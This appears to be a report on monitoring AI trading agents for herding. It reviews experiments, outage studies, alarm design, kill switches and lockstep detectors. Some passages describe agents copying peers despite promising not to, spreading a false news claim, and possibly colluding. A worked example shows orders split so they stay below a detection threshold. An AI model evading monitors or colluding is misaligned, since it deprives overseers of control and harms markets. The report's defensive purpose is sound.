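Watching the agents trade, no matter for how long, does not reveal whether they are imitating each other or responding to a shared cause. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, after a person and a mirror image that move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell from the movements alone whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or both respond to something else.

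A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose each agent sells x shares because of common inputs, plus a fraction β of the average amount that all the agents sell. The average sale is then:

Average sale = x / (1 − β)

Agents could sell an average of 100 shares because x is 100 and nobody imitates, or because x is 50 and β is 0.5. The order flow is the same in both cases, but blocking messages would halve the selling only in the second.

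The order of the trades isn't enough to tell imitation from a shared cause either. If one agent sells a minute before the others, the others may have copied it, or they may have been slower to read the same headline.

Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) concludes that inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows each person's reference group, the people whose behaviour might affect that person's own. Researchers usually have to guess this group for human traders, but for AI agents it may be on record, because software delivers every message the agents read.

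### Two hundred agents with and without peers

Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept such a record in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. They ran 200 trading agents from 1 to 9 October 2026, 50 each on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Every agent managed $100,000 of simulated money at live market prices and tried to earn more than SPY, an S&P 500 fund.

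The agents worked in groups of ten, all on the same model. For each model, one group was isolated and the other four could communicate in different ways:

- a competitive message board, which scored each agent against the rest of its group;
- a collaborative board, with one score for the whole team;
- a collaborative board whose members could also "ping" a named peer to wake it up;
- "peer memory", in which agents could read one another's notes but not send messages.

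The agents had no instructions to agree or to copy. Each time an agent started, the platform saved a fixed copy of the posts or notes the agent was about to read.

Fayaz and colleagues measured how much two agents' stock holdings overlapped, leaving out SPY. If one agent had 20% of its account in a company and the other had 12%, their overlap in that company was 12%. The table shows the average overlap between members of each group over the seven trading days.

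| Group | DeepSeek | Grok | Opus | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 14% | 8% | 18% | 2% |
| Competitive board | 30% | 20% | 31% | 0% |
| Collaborative board | 31% | 36% | 15% | 18% |
| Board with pings | 34% | 44% | 16% | 1% |
| Peer memory | 40% | 11% | 15% | 1% |

Agents in the isolated groups cannot see one another, so the overlap among them serves as a no-peer baseline. For DeepSeek, more than half of the overlap in every communicating group was above that baseline. The pattern was similar on Grok's three boards. Sol's agents kept most of their money in SPY, so they had little else in common.

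The Opus results show why the baseline matters. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. Anyone who studied only the collaborative board would have seen ten agents exchange messages and all buy the same stock, and would probably have attributed the purchases to the messages.

Communication can also lead agents to make different choices. In Grok's peer-memory group, at least five agents wrote that their peers' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy them, and the group's overlap stayed close to the baseline. They did not apply this rule consistently. One agent promised to hold different stocks from two of its peers, then bought three stocks it had read about in their notes.

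### The morning queue

One weakness of the comparison between groups is that each combination of model and communication method had only one group, so a single persuasive post on the first morning could have determined how a whole group behaved. Fayaz and colleagues therefore also used an accident of scheduling.

Each morning the platform started the 50 agents on each model from a queue, at most nine at a time. The order changed daily and was unrelated to the agents' earlier returns or activity. Two members of a group that started within a minute of each other could not see each other's morning posts, but if they started far enough apart, the later one could almost always see the earlier one's. Who saw whose post therefore depended on the queue order and was effectively random.

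On the message boards, seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a new phrase of at least eight words from it (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8). Pairs of agents that could not see each other's posts still shared such a phrase 14% of the time, because they had received the same research or filled in the same template.

Trades, by contrast, showed no clear effect of seeing a peer's post. Communicating pairs ordered the same stock in the same direction on 21% of mornings, compared with 11% for isolated pairs. But agents that could see a peer's fresh post matched its trades 0.9 percentage points less often than those that could not. The agents that could see the post had started later, which may itself affect trading, so Fayaz and colleagues made the same comparison in the isolated groups. There, the later agents matched 3.3 points less often. The estimated effect of seeing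 the post is therefore an increase of 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 9.3, so the effect could be zero or moderately large.

A longer experiment could settle this. It would need about 11 times as much data, or nearly 80 trading days, to narrow the interval to two points on either side.

### Slower imitation

Some influence took days to spread. On Opus's collaborative board, one agent posted a rule on 2 October to halve its holding of a chip-stock fund if the fund lagged the market by more than 2% in a day while certain other funds rose. Five members restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten had it in their plans before trading opened on 5 October. Only one Opus agent outside the group used it.

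Another rule probably did not spread by imitation, though it looked just as contagious. Every member of Opus's board with pings adopted the same warning level for the riskier end of the bond market, and three said they had taken it from the board. But nine of the ten agents on Opus's competitive board wrote down the same level, and no post there mentioned it. An agent's own account of where it got an idea is therefore weak evidence of imitation.

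The clearest difference was in selling, which matters most for crashes. In isolated groups, 14–53% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock. In communicating groups the range was 40–91%, and all 16 had a higher share than the isolated group using the same model. These 16 comparisons are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be, because each isolated group was the baseline for four of them. If one isolated group's sales were unusually scattered by chance, all four comparisons would exaggerate the difference.

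Imitation can also spread a false common input. On 6 October, a DeepSeek agent mistook a report about a March attack for news of a new one and recorded the mistake in its notes. A second agent repeated the claim within two and a half minutes. A third checked it and published a correction five minutes later, but three days after that the first agent's notes still listed the attack as new.

Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it about real markets. The simulated orders did not move prices, so agents could not react to price changes that their peers had caused. The four models also delegated their research to the same set of other models, which may have made their decisions more alike. A software fault on the first day cancelled 91 sessions, all in communicating groups. Fayaz and colleagues developed their analysis after seeing interim results and describe the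 study as exploratory.

### Why agents that rarely imitate can still act in lockstep

The experiment in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) seems at first to suggest that lockstep is less likely. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, gave language models a test of herding that 32 finance professionals in London had taken for a 2009 study. Eight traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, the trader states what it would do for each possible signal. A trader that would buy in both cases is ignoring its own information.

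In the simpler version of the test, the models ignored their signals and traded anyway in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals. In those cases the models always traded against the crowd. In a version where following the crowd can be profitable, the models never ignored their signals. The professionals ignored theirs in 28.5% of decisions. They traded regardless of the signal in 12% of decisions and stayed out regardless of it in 16.5%.

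The models' independence was partly a mistake. They usually valued the asset using their own signal and ignored what earlier trades revealed, although following the crowd would have been the better choice in more than a third of decisions in the second version. When Hansen and Lee told the models each time following was the better choice, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. An owner who instructs an agent to maximise profit could therefore increase imitation without intending to.

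Agents that never imitate can still act in lockstep if they share a signal. The test gives each trader a separate signal, but real agents often share one. Suppose the asset is worth 100, so buying is correct, and each signal is right 70% of the time. If 1,000 agents each follow their own signal, about 700 buy and 300 sell, and there is almost no chance that most of them are wrong. If all 1,000 receive the same signal, they all take the same side without copying one another, and 30% of the time it is the wrong side.

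A shared model can have the same effect even when the signal is correct. Hansen and Lee ran another version in which red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Any number of copies would have done the same. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this mistake, and today's models may not either. Hansen and Lee deliberately did not study the effects of many traders using one model.

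Their agents also saw only other traders' actions, whereas Fayaz and colleagues' agents could read their peers' arguments. This may be one reason imitation was more visible in the later study.

### Removing one cause at a time

A monitor can look for the cause by removing one candidate at a time and checking whether the agents still act alike.

To test for imitation, an investigator can run copies of some agents with the same model, news and tools but without messages from peers. Live prices reflect the other agents' trades, so a copy that sells because the price is falling may still be following its peers indirectly. Running some copies on prices from just before the episode would help show whether this is happening.

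Logs of what each agent read can rule out imitation more easily than they can prove it. An agent cannot have directly copied a message it never received. But an agent that did receive the message might still have reached the same decision on its own, as the Opus agents with the same bond-market level did.

Randomly delaying messages provides stronger evidence. A platform could hold back peers' messages for a few minutes, varying the delay at random, while delivering news to everyone at once. If agents that receive the messages late also trade late, they are responding to the messages. The analyst needs to compare agents within the same morning or episode, because the mix of pairs and the amount of posting vary from day to day. When Fayaz and colleagues pooled all mornings, this variation made agents that could see a post seem less likely to reuse its wording than agents that could not (12%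 against 14%). Short delays would not detect the influence of rules that take days to spread.

A monitor can test whether a shared model caused the agents to act alike by replaying the recorded inputs through a different model. In experiments by Li and Bandyopadhyay, replacing Mistral with Qwen changed the agents from all buying to all selling. They also found that the direction each model favoured largely accounted for the agreement between pairs of agents, which left little for influence between agents to explain. If the second model makes the same decisions, the cause may be the news or a mistake that both models share.

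Replays can also test the other common inputs by leaving out the headline, a tool's output or a risk rule. They need no real trades, so a monitor could run them during an episode. But each replay covers only one decision and cannot reproduce the chain of reactions that would have followed a different decision.

### Outages as natural experiments

Sometimes a common input disappears without any intervention, as when ChatGPT has an outage. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell significantly during these outages, especially for companies with news just before or during the outage. That shows people were using ChatGPT to trade, but not that it made them trade alike. Research described in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) comes closer to showing this. It found that private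 investors' trades began to match the sentiment of AI tools almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that the match weakened during outages.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests for lockstep more directly by comparing 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. Private investors traded 5.6% less during outages, and stocks moved together less. The strongest common movement explained 11% of the variation in returns during outages and 17% at other times.

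But the unsigned imbalance of private investors' orders, the study's closest equivalent to VPIN, did not change significantly. So a shared model may make many stocks move together without making the orders for each one more lopsided, and VPIN would not detect that.

The signed imbalance varied more from one interval to the next during outages, which He takes as evidence that ChatGPT normally makes investors' decisions more alike. Part of this increase could be chance. The average number of trades per interval fell from about 65 to 61, and if trades were independent, that alone would make the imbalance vary about 3% more. The sample has 1.56 million observations but only 21 outages, and some investors probably switched to other models. He also cites a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT that seems to suggest the opposite, because investors' holdings became more correlated during the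 ban.

During an outage, a person can trade without ChatGPT, but an AI agent whose model is offline cannot decide anything, so lockstep among the affected agents will end whatever its cause. The useful evidence comes from agents on other models. If they also stop acting alike, they were probably following the agents that went offline or reacting to the price changes those agents caused.

An outage works as an experiment only if its timing is unrelated to the market. He identified the causes of 11 outages, such as software bugs and power failures, and none seemed related to trading. But a market crash could cause an outage if it led thousands of agents to overload a provider.

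Broker outages can help distinguish the effects of a shared platform from those of a shared model. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2021) compared outages at Robinhood with outages at traditional brokers in *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality*. A monitor could similarly use outages at a data service that agents on several models use.

| Test | If agents act less alike | If they act just as alike |
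|---|---|---|
| Remove peers' messages | Imitation contributed | Common inputs, or price changes caused by peers, are enough |
| Delay peers' messages at random | Agents respond quickly to one another | No fast imitation, but slow imitation is possible |
| Replay without the headline | The news contributed | The cause lies in the model, tools, rules or peers |
| Replay through another model | The original model contributed | The cause is another input or a mistake both models share |
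| Replay without a tool or risk rule | The tool or rule contributed | The agents did not need it to act alike |
| Watch other agents during a model outage | They were following the agents that stopped, or the prices those agents moved | They had their own reasons |

More than one test may come back positive, because causes can reinforce each other. In the earlier example with x at 50 and β at 0.5, removing the headline behind x would stop all the selling, and blocking messages would stop half of it. These effects add up to 150%, so they can't be read as the share of selling each cause produced. The tests can only estimate how much selling would stop if a particular cause were removed.

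## How to set the alarm and what it should trigger

An alarm for dangerous lockstep will usually be wrong, even if the measure behind it is good, because crashes are rare. Just before the flash crash of 2010, VPIN was at a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days. An alarm set at that level would have gone off on those 26 ordinary days and on the day of the crash, so only 1 alarm in 27, or 3.7%, would have been right. An alarm set at VPIN's level an hour earlier would have given more notice, but only 1 alarm in 72 would have been right. Even these figures overstate how well an alarm would have worked, because nobody could have known in advance which level to choose.

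The same problem affects any measure. Suppose that dangerous lockstep occurs on one trading day in 1,000, or about once every four years, and that an alarm catches 90% of those days and goes off by mistake on 1% of the others. Over 1,000 days, it will go off about 0.9 times for a real event and 10 times by mistake, so about 8% of alarms will be right. Catching every real event would raise that share only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

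A monitor also takes many readings a day. The New York trading day contains 78 five-minute windows. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm on 54% of days. A monitor that watched 5,000 stocks would take 390,000 readings a day, so it would need a false alarm rate of one in 390,000 to average one false alarm a day.

### What a false halt may cost

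Whether an unreliable alarm is worth having depends on what people do when it goes off. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, B the harm that a halt prevents if the alarm is right, and C the cost of the halt if it is wrong. A halt is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives a threshold:

Halt if p > C / (B + C)

If p is 1/27, halts are worthwhile only if each one prevents more than 26 times as much harm in a real crash as a false halt causes. If halts prevent only half of a crash's damage, the crash must do more than 52 times as much harm as a false halt. A crash does less damage than the fall in share prices suggests. When prices recover within minutes, as in 2010, the lasting losses fall mainly on people who traded at the wrong prices.

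A graded response makes an unreliable alarm more useful. Staff can look at the records, slow the agents' orders or stop them. The table uses invented costs for a crash that would do $100 million of damage.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Average gain if p is 3.7% | Best choice if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | $10,000 | $5 million | $0.18 million | 0.2–1.4% |
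| Slow | $500,000 | $40 million | $1.0 million | 1.4–10% |
| Stop | $5 million | $80 million | −$1.9 million | Above 10% |

With these costs, an alarm that is right once in 27 times justifies slowing the agents but not stopping them. While the orders are slowed, staff can check accounts and news, and what they find will change p. Suppose this check lets them dismiss 90% of false alarms but also makes them wrongly dismiss 10% of real ones. Of 27 alarms, an average of 2.6 false ones and 0.9 real ones would remain. That would raise p to 26%, enough to justify a stop.

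The check has to be fast, because in 2010 only 13 minutes passed between the start of the mutual fund's sale and the exchange's pause. Slowing the orders would give staff more time, which may be its main benefit.

### Rehearsing an alarm without real cases

To estimate p, a supervisor needs to know how often the alarm detects real lockstep, but no one has a collection of confirmed cases among AI agents. The best substitute is to add artificial lockstep to records of ordinary trading and measure how often the alarm detects it.

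Suppose that 1,000 agents normally buy or sell independently with equal probability, and that the alarm goes off when the imbalance by agents exceeds 0.10 in either direction. Chance alone would set it off about once in 700 windows. If an analyst makes 50 of the agents sell together, the alarm detects the episode about 5% of the time. The detection rate rises to about 50% with 100 agents and 95% with 150. Real agents are never fully independent, so an analyst should test the alarm by adding these episodes to recorded trading data. The alarm would probably need a higher threshold there.

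The rehearsal should also include decoys that should not trigger a stop, such as one large pension fund selling its holdings or a thousand agents correctly buying an underpriced share. Someone other than the alarm's designers should choose the episodes and decoys, so the designers can't adjust the settings to fit them.

The next step is to run the alarm on live data without acting on it. This measures the false-alarm rate, but slowly. If an alarm stays silent for 250 ordinary trading days, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2% a day (the upper end of a 95% interval), or three false alarms a year.

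People also need to rehearse. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the Bank's experience with stress simulations that run over several rounds so that financial firms can respond to one another's actions. A similar exercise could test whether brokers can find and slow the right agents within minutes.

### Freezes, pauses and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena tested several responses in a simulated market where a false headline made agents sell all their shares. Freezing the agents' orders worked best, reducing the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. A simple rule outside the language model triggered the freeze. Keeping the trigger outside the model matters because a model takes time to answer and may keep selling if it treats a false headline as true.

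The freeze also stopped trading by mistake in calm hours, more often with some models than with others. An operator would therefore have to set the rule separately for each model and check it again after every update. Freezing all the agents' orders also blocks agents that would have bought after the fall. Blocking only sales would keep those buyers in the market, but it would trap owners with good reasons to sell.

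None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that American exchanges already use for single stocks. Under this system, Limit Up-Limit Down, a large stock can usually trade only within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The simulated falls were probably too brief to meet the 15-second condition, because the agents sold in bursts and other traders then bought.

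Automatic stop-losses, which sell an investor's shares after a set loss, made the falls much worse. If 400 agents hold 300 shares each and all have a stop-loss at 3%, the first 3% fall triggers orders to sell 120,000 shares at once. When a seller spread a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the same market fell only 2.6%. Although a single stop-loss may protect an investor, thousands of identical ones work like the portfolio insurance of 1987.

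Other hard limits on losses, also enforced outside the model, did prevent the crash. When an agent reaches a limit, the limit should therefore restrict further trading and not force a sale.

Few designs include such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found no description of a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. They also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks had no kill switch (a control that shuts a system down immediately) for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures.

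### Changing the agents' rules in advance

Some remedies need no alarm. Kohli tested changes to the agents themselves in his simulated market, comparing runs that were identical except for the remedy. Three changes together reduced the worst falls caused by the agents' trading by 63%, so a fall of 1% would become one of about 0.37%:

- varied risk rules, so that agents do not all sell at the same level of volatility;
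- staged execution, which spreads each agent's trades over several days;
- a participation limit, which restricts the agents' trading when their combined orders become too large a part of the market.

Varied rules worked best for agents that sell when volatility rises, because different settings make them sell at different times. Staged execution worked best for agents that halve their holdings after a large loss. In Kohli's model, the market gradually absorbs an imbalance, and the square-root rule for prices applies only to what remains. If the market absorbs half of the remainder each day, selling 4% of a day's volume on each of four days keeps the imbalance at or below 7.5%, compared with 16% when the full amount is sold at once. The largest price fall is then about 32% smaller.

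The three changes had no measurable cost for clients, and in the standard simulation they made clients better off by the equivalent of 0.36% a year. But a real client who has to sell over several days risks the price falling further in the meantime. A broker that staged its clients' sales while its rivals did not might lose customers, which is an argument for applying the rule to everyone.

Adding more model providers made the falls slightly worse, by 0.2%. One reason is that models from different providers have many views in common. Kohli estimates that agents at today's concentration of chatbot use vary as much as about 2.0 independent investors, and that spreading use perfectly evenly over many providers would raise this only to 3.5. The other reason is that synchronized risk rules, rather than views, caused most of the market-wide selling in his simulation. Adding random noise to the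 agents' views also made the falls worse.

More providers would help with a different problem, the compromise of a single provider, which would do about 5.7 times as much damage at today's concentration as in a diversified market. Kohli cites a mathematical paper in which Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that investors cannot diversify away the risk from shared models, so regulators must prevent it. He agrees about prevention but would direct it at the risk rules as well as the choice of model.

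The evidence for all these remedies comes from two simulations, which cover different dangers. Kohli's remedies act over days, which is too slow for agents that all sell within four minutes of a headline. A freeze can act in time but would do little about agents that sell steadily for a week.

### Would a price-based halt be enough?

If an exchange halts trading when prices fall past a set limit, the halt works whether the cause is one fund, a software fault or a thousand AI agents. Prices are public, so everybody can check whether the limit was reached. A lockstep detector needs private records and will often be wrong. If price-based halts work well enough, the detector may not be worth building.

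An alarm could in principle act earlier than such halts, which are usually criticized for acting only after prices have moved. If 200 of Wang and Saxena's simulated agents each decide once every 240 seconds, one of them decides every 1.2 seconds. If a false headline makes 93% of them sell, the first 20 decisions will take 24 seconds and include about 19 sales, with about nine tenths of the agents' shares still unsold. If agents normally bought or sold with equal probability, at least 18 sales in 20 decisions would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 sets of 20 decisions.

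A monitor that checked every 24 seconds would make nearly 1,000 checks a day, and chance alone would set off its alarm about once a week for a single stock. An alarm would justify slowing the agents but probably not stopping them. The monitor also requires live, labelled records, which no supervisor is known to have.

Price-based halts can also miss falls that are too small or too brief. The single-stock pause missed every simulated headline crash. Kohli's simulation includes the rule that halts the whole American market after a 7% fall, but the typical worst fall caused by his agents was less than 1%. A supervisor might reasonably decide that a fall this small doesn't need a halt.

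The better argument for a detector is that the right remedy depends on the cause, which a price-based halt does not reveal. Agents still acting on a false headline after a five-minute halt will try to sell again. The detector's records could help staff find the cause during the halt, and could let a supervisor stop only the agents that use a faulty model while everyone else trades.

Price-based halts should therefore remain the last defence, however research on lockstep turns out. A detector would be worth using only if it gave earlier warnings or better diagnoses in rehearsals that also included these halts.

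### How a public alarm changes behaviour

If traders know that a halt is near, some will sell early to avoid being trapped. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. AI agents could make the effect stronger, since they can all read a published figure within seconds. The alarm would then become another common input and could cause the lockstep it was supposed to detect.

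Suppose each rise of 0.01 in a published herding measure makes agents sell enough to raise it by another 0.005. An initial rise of 0.10 would then grow to 0.20. If the alarm were set at 0.15, publishing the measure would cause a halt after a harmless initial rise.

Owners could also shape their orders to stay below the threshold. A firm that wants its 500 agents to sell a net 50,000 shares without raising the imbalance by agents could have 250 of them buy one share each and the other 250 sell 201 shares each. The numbers of buyers and sellers would be equal, so the imbalance by agents would be zero, but the imbalance by shares would be 0.99. An alarm that used both measures would be harder to avoid, as would one that counted owners instead of agents.

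Agents that learn from their results might find such tricks without anybody intending it. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*. It reports that he also warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

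Keeping the threshold secret would reduce both problems but create others. Brokers could not prepare for a rule they did not know, and a leak would give some traders an unfair advantage. Agents would also detect when their orders slowed down and might send them through another broker.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the live readings and the early stages private, and to publish the rule for a full stop. This would fit the Bank of England's usual practice. Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise a concern first with the firms involved and then with regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

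### Rules in force and proposals

The rules in force deal with price falls and individual firms. American exchanges have the single-stock and market-wide halts described above. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits. In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. India requires tags on automated orders, but the tags need not identify the model. None of these rules requires anyone to measure how similar AI agents' decisions are.

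The Bank of England has come closest to proposing something new. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility. She said supervisors now have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour, as well as whether firms use models well. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested that agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

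These are research ideas, not draft rules, and the Bank is exploring them through its simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank. If agents were also given public objectives, an agent that kept its shares during a crash to protect the market could lose its owner's money.

The speech was still a change of position for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient (Seers, 2026, Reuters). Breeden said that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. That casts doubt on one of Robinhood's main safeguards, the customer's approval of each trade.

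Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank rejected this in April and said it was running scenarios and simulations, with tests that would focus on herding.

Hall has also become more worried, or at least more specific. In October 2025 he told the committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The statements are compatible, since the first was about current use and the second about what agents could do.

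The Financial Policy Committee as a whole takes a similar view. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It noted that harm could arise even if every agent did what its owner intended. Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Those records would supply much of the data a lockstep detector needs, but they would also have to include the model version.

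International bodies have concentrated on other risks. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI, covering matters such as management oversight, testing and incident management within firms. FSB recommendations are not legally binding. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 finance ministers about AI. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) lists the dangers as cyberattacks, concentrated investment in AI companies and trading with borrowed money, but does not include agents that trade alike.

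Among US officials, House Democrats have addressed lockstep most directly, in 13 questions they sent the SEC in June. The questions do not require brokers to change anything.

The case for waiting is that large firms rarely let agents trade alone. In a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions, but only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to make trading decisions by itself.

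However, the survey covers only regulated British firms' own use of AI, and about 100 firms completed it in full. A survey of this kind would not count Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts, which belong to private customers in another country. The survey also found that three suppliers provided 79% of the firms' reported cloud and computing services, and only 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore affect many firms at once, even if people still make every trading decision.

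## How to apply the measure outside markets

VPIN compares buying with selling, but most of what agents do outside markets, such as downloading a program, has no opposite. If an analyst counted every download as a purchase, VPIN would always be 1, whether or not the agents were acting alike.

A monitor can use the same method outside markets with different inputs. The type of action, such as downloading or ordering, replaces the side of a trade. A limited resource, such as a shop's stock, replaces market depth, and the number of actions replaces volume. The monitor also has to record each action's target, because a thousand agents downloading a thousand different programs are not in lockstep.

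| Environment | Action and target | Limited resource | What to count | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchasing | Ordering the same product or from the same seller | Stock, or the seller's ability to deliver | Orders per hour | Shortages and failed deliveries |
| Software packages | Installing a package with the same name | Time to find and remove a malicious package | Agents requesting the name per day | One malicious package reaches many computers |
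| Shared computing services | Sending requests to the same service | Spare capacity | Requests per second | An outage |
| Social platforms | Liking or following the same page or account | Moderators' time and space in readers' feeds | Accounts acting per hour | False popularity |

The herding measure works outside markets if p is the share of agents that usually take the action. If 2% of agents order a certain product on a normal day and 30% order it today, they are acting unusually alike. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much of the product is in stock.

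### A thousand agents and one failed service

Suppose 1,000 agents use a service that can answer 100 requests a second. The service fails, and the agents' software retries whenever the clock reaches a multiple of ten seconds. When the service recovers, 1,000 requests arrive in the same second. It answers 100 and rejects 900, which the agents send again ten seconds later. The last agents get their answers in the tenth wave, 90 seconds after the first.

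The agents send 5,500 requests over those ten cycles, or 55 a second on average. Averaged over the whole period, the load would appear to be about half the service's capacity. Second-by-second counts would show ten times the capacity in the first wave and no requests in the next nine seconds. In that first cycle, the variance of requests per second is 1,000 times what it would be if each agent had picked its second independently, so the effective number of agents is 1.

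The agents could run on a thousand different models and still do this, because the retry rule is in the software around the model. The fix is also in that software. If each agent waited a random time of up to 20 seconds before retrying, about 50 requests would arrive each second, and the service could answer them all within 20 seconds.

A single faulty agent could also send 1,000 requests in one second. The load on the service would be the same, but the operator could block that agent. As in markets, telling the two cases apart requires records of who acted.

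### Detectors built for fake accounts

Social networks have had such records for years, and Facebook has used them to find groups of accounts controlled by spammers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that searches for lockstep in "likes", which users give to the pages of companies and other organisations. It looks for at least n accounts that all liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling within a set period. The periods can differ from page to page. The version Facebook used also includes accounts that missed a few of the pages.

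The search starts from many randomly chosen likes. For each one, it alternates between adjusting the periods to include more accounts and swapping pages to include more of those accounts' likes.

Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose a spammer wants 1,000 accounts to like 100 pages each, for a total of 100,000 likes. All 1,000 accounts can safely like the first four pages, but only 19 can like each of the other 96 in the same week, which reduces the total to 5,824. A cleverer pattern might produce more, but simply having every account like every page fails, even though no single account does anything unusual.

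Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly selected groups that CopyCatch had found, and all were deceitful. Fake accounts were behind only five. In 13, malicious browser extensions had produced the likes, so shared software had made the accounts act alike. A faulty tool could do the same to AI agents that share it. The investigation does not show how many groups CopyCatch missed, because nobody knows which likes on Facebook are genuine. In tests with artificial attacks, groups close to the minimum size were hard to find in a single run.

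SynchroTrap, a later system at Facebook, also covers actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, explain how it works. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same target, or come from the same internet address, within a set time such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions:

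Similarity = matches / (actions of A + actions of B − matches)

If one account took ten actions, another took eight, and six actions matched, the two accounts took 12 distinct actions between them and their similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats linked accounts as one group. Two accounts that aren't similar enough to be linked directly can therefore end up in the same group because both resemble a third.

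In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. Facebook's existing detectors for likes, Instagram follows and logins had missed most of the accounts SynchroTrap found in those categories.

The high precision depends on honest users acting in diverse ways, an assumption that AI agents break. Cao and colleagues observed this diversity among ordinary users, and Facebook's staff found that almost everyone in a group of more than 200 accounts was malicious. But a thousand honest agents that check the same website every morning would also form a large group, and agents hosted by the same cloud company may even share internet addresses. Group membership is therefore evidence that agents act alike but not that they have bad intent, so the threshold would have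 to be based on how alike honest agents normally are.

These detectors need identities and targets but no prices, whereas VPIN needs prices and volumes but no identities. One huge buyer can raise VPIN but would not trigger these detectors, which look for groups. A thousand agents that each order the same product once would escape CopyCatch because they share only one target. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap both look for accounts that keep acting together, so they are better at finding lasting connections than at catching a sudden rush. SynchroTrap was also slow, taking a few hours for daily comparisons and about 15 hours for weekly ones.

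Later work addressed some of these limits. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) points out that CopyCatch's minimum sizes are hard to choose and that smaller attacks escape detection. *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (2016) applied lockstep detection to software downloads. Its method found 470 groups in under eight seconds, while the researchers' rebuilt version of CopyCatch took ten minutes to find 139. The comparison used a single computer process, whereas Facebook ran CopyCatch on more than 1,000 machines.

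*Social Fingerprinting* (2017) reports that newer social media bots looked like genuine accounts individually and stood out only as a group. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, generalised group detection by linking accounts through any trace of behaviour they share. A monitor could link AI agents in the same way, using whatever traces of behaviour are in its logs.

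### Package names that do not exist

Programmers build software from ready-made packages, which anyone can publish to public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker publishes malicious code under the invented name, everyone who follows the recommendation will install it.

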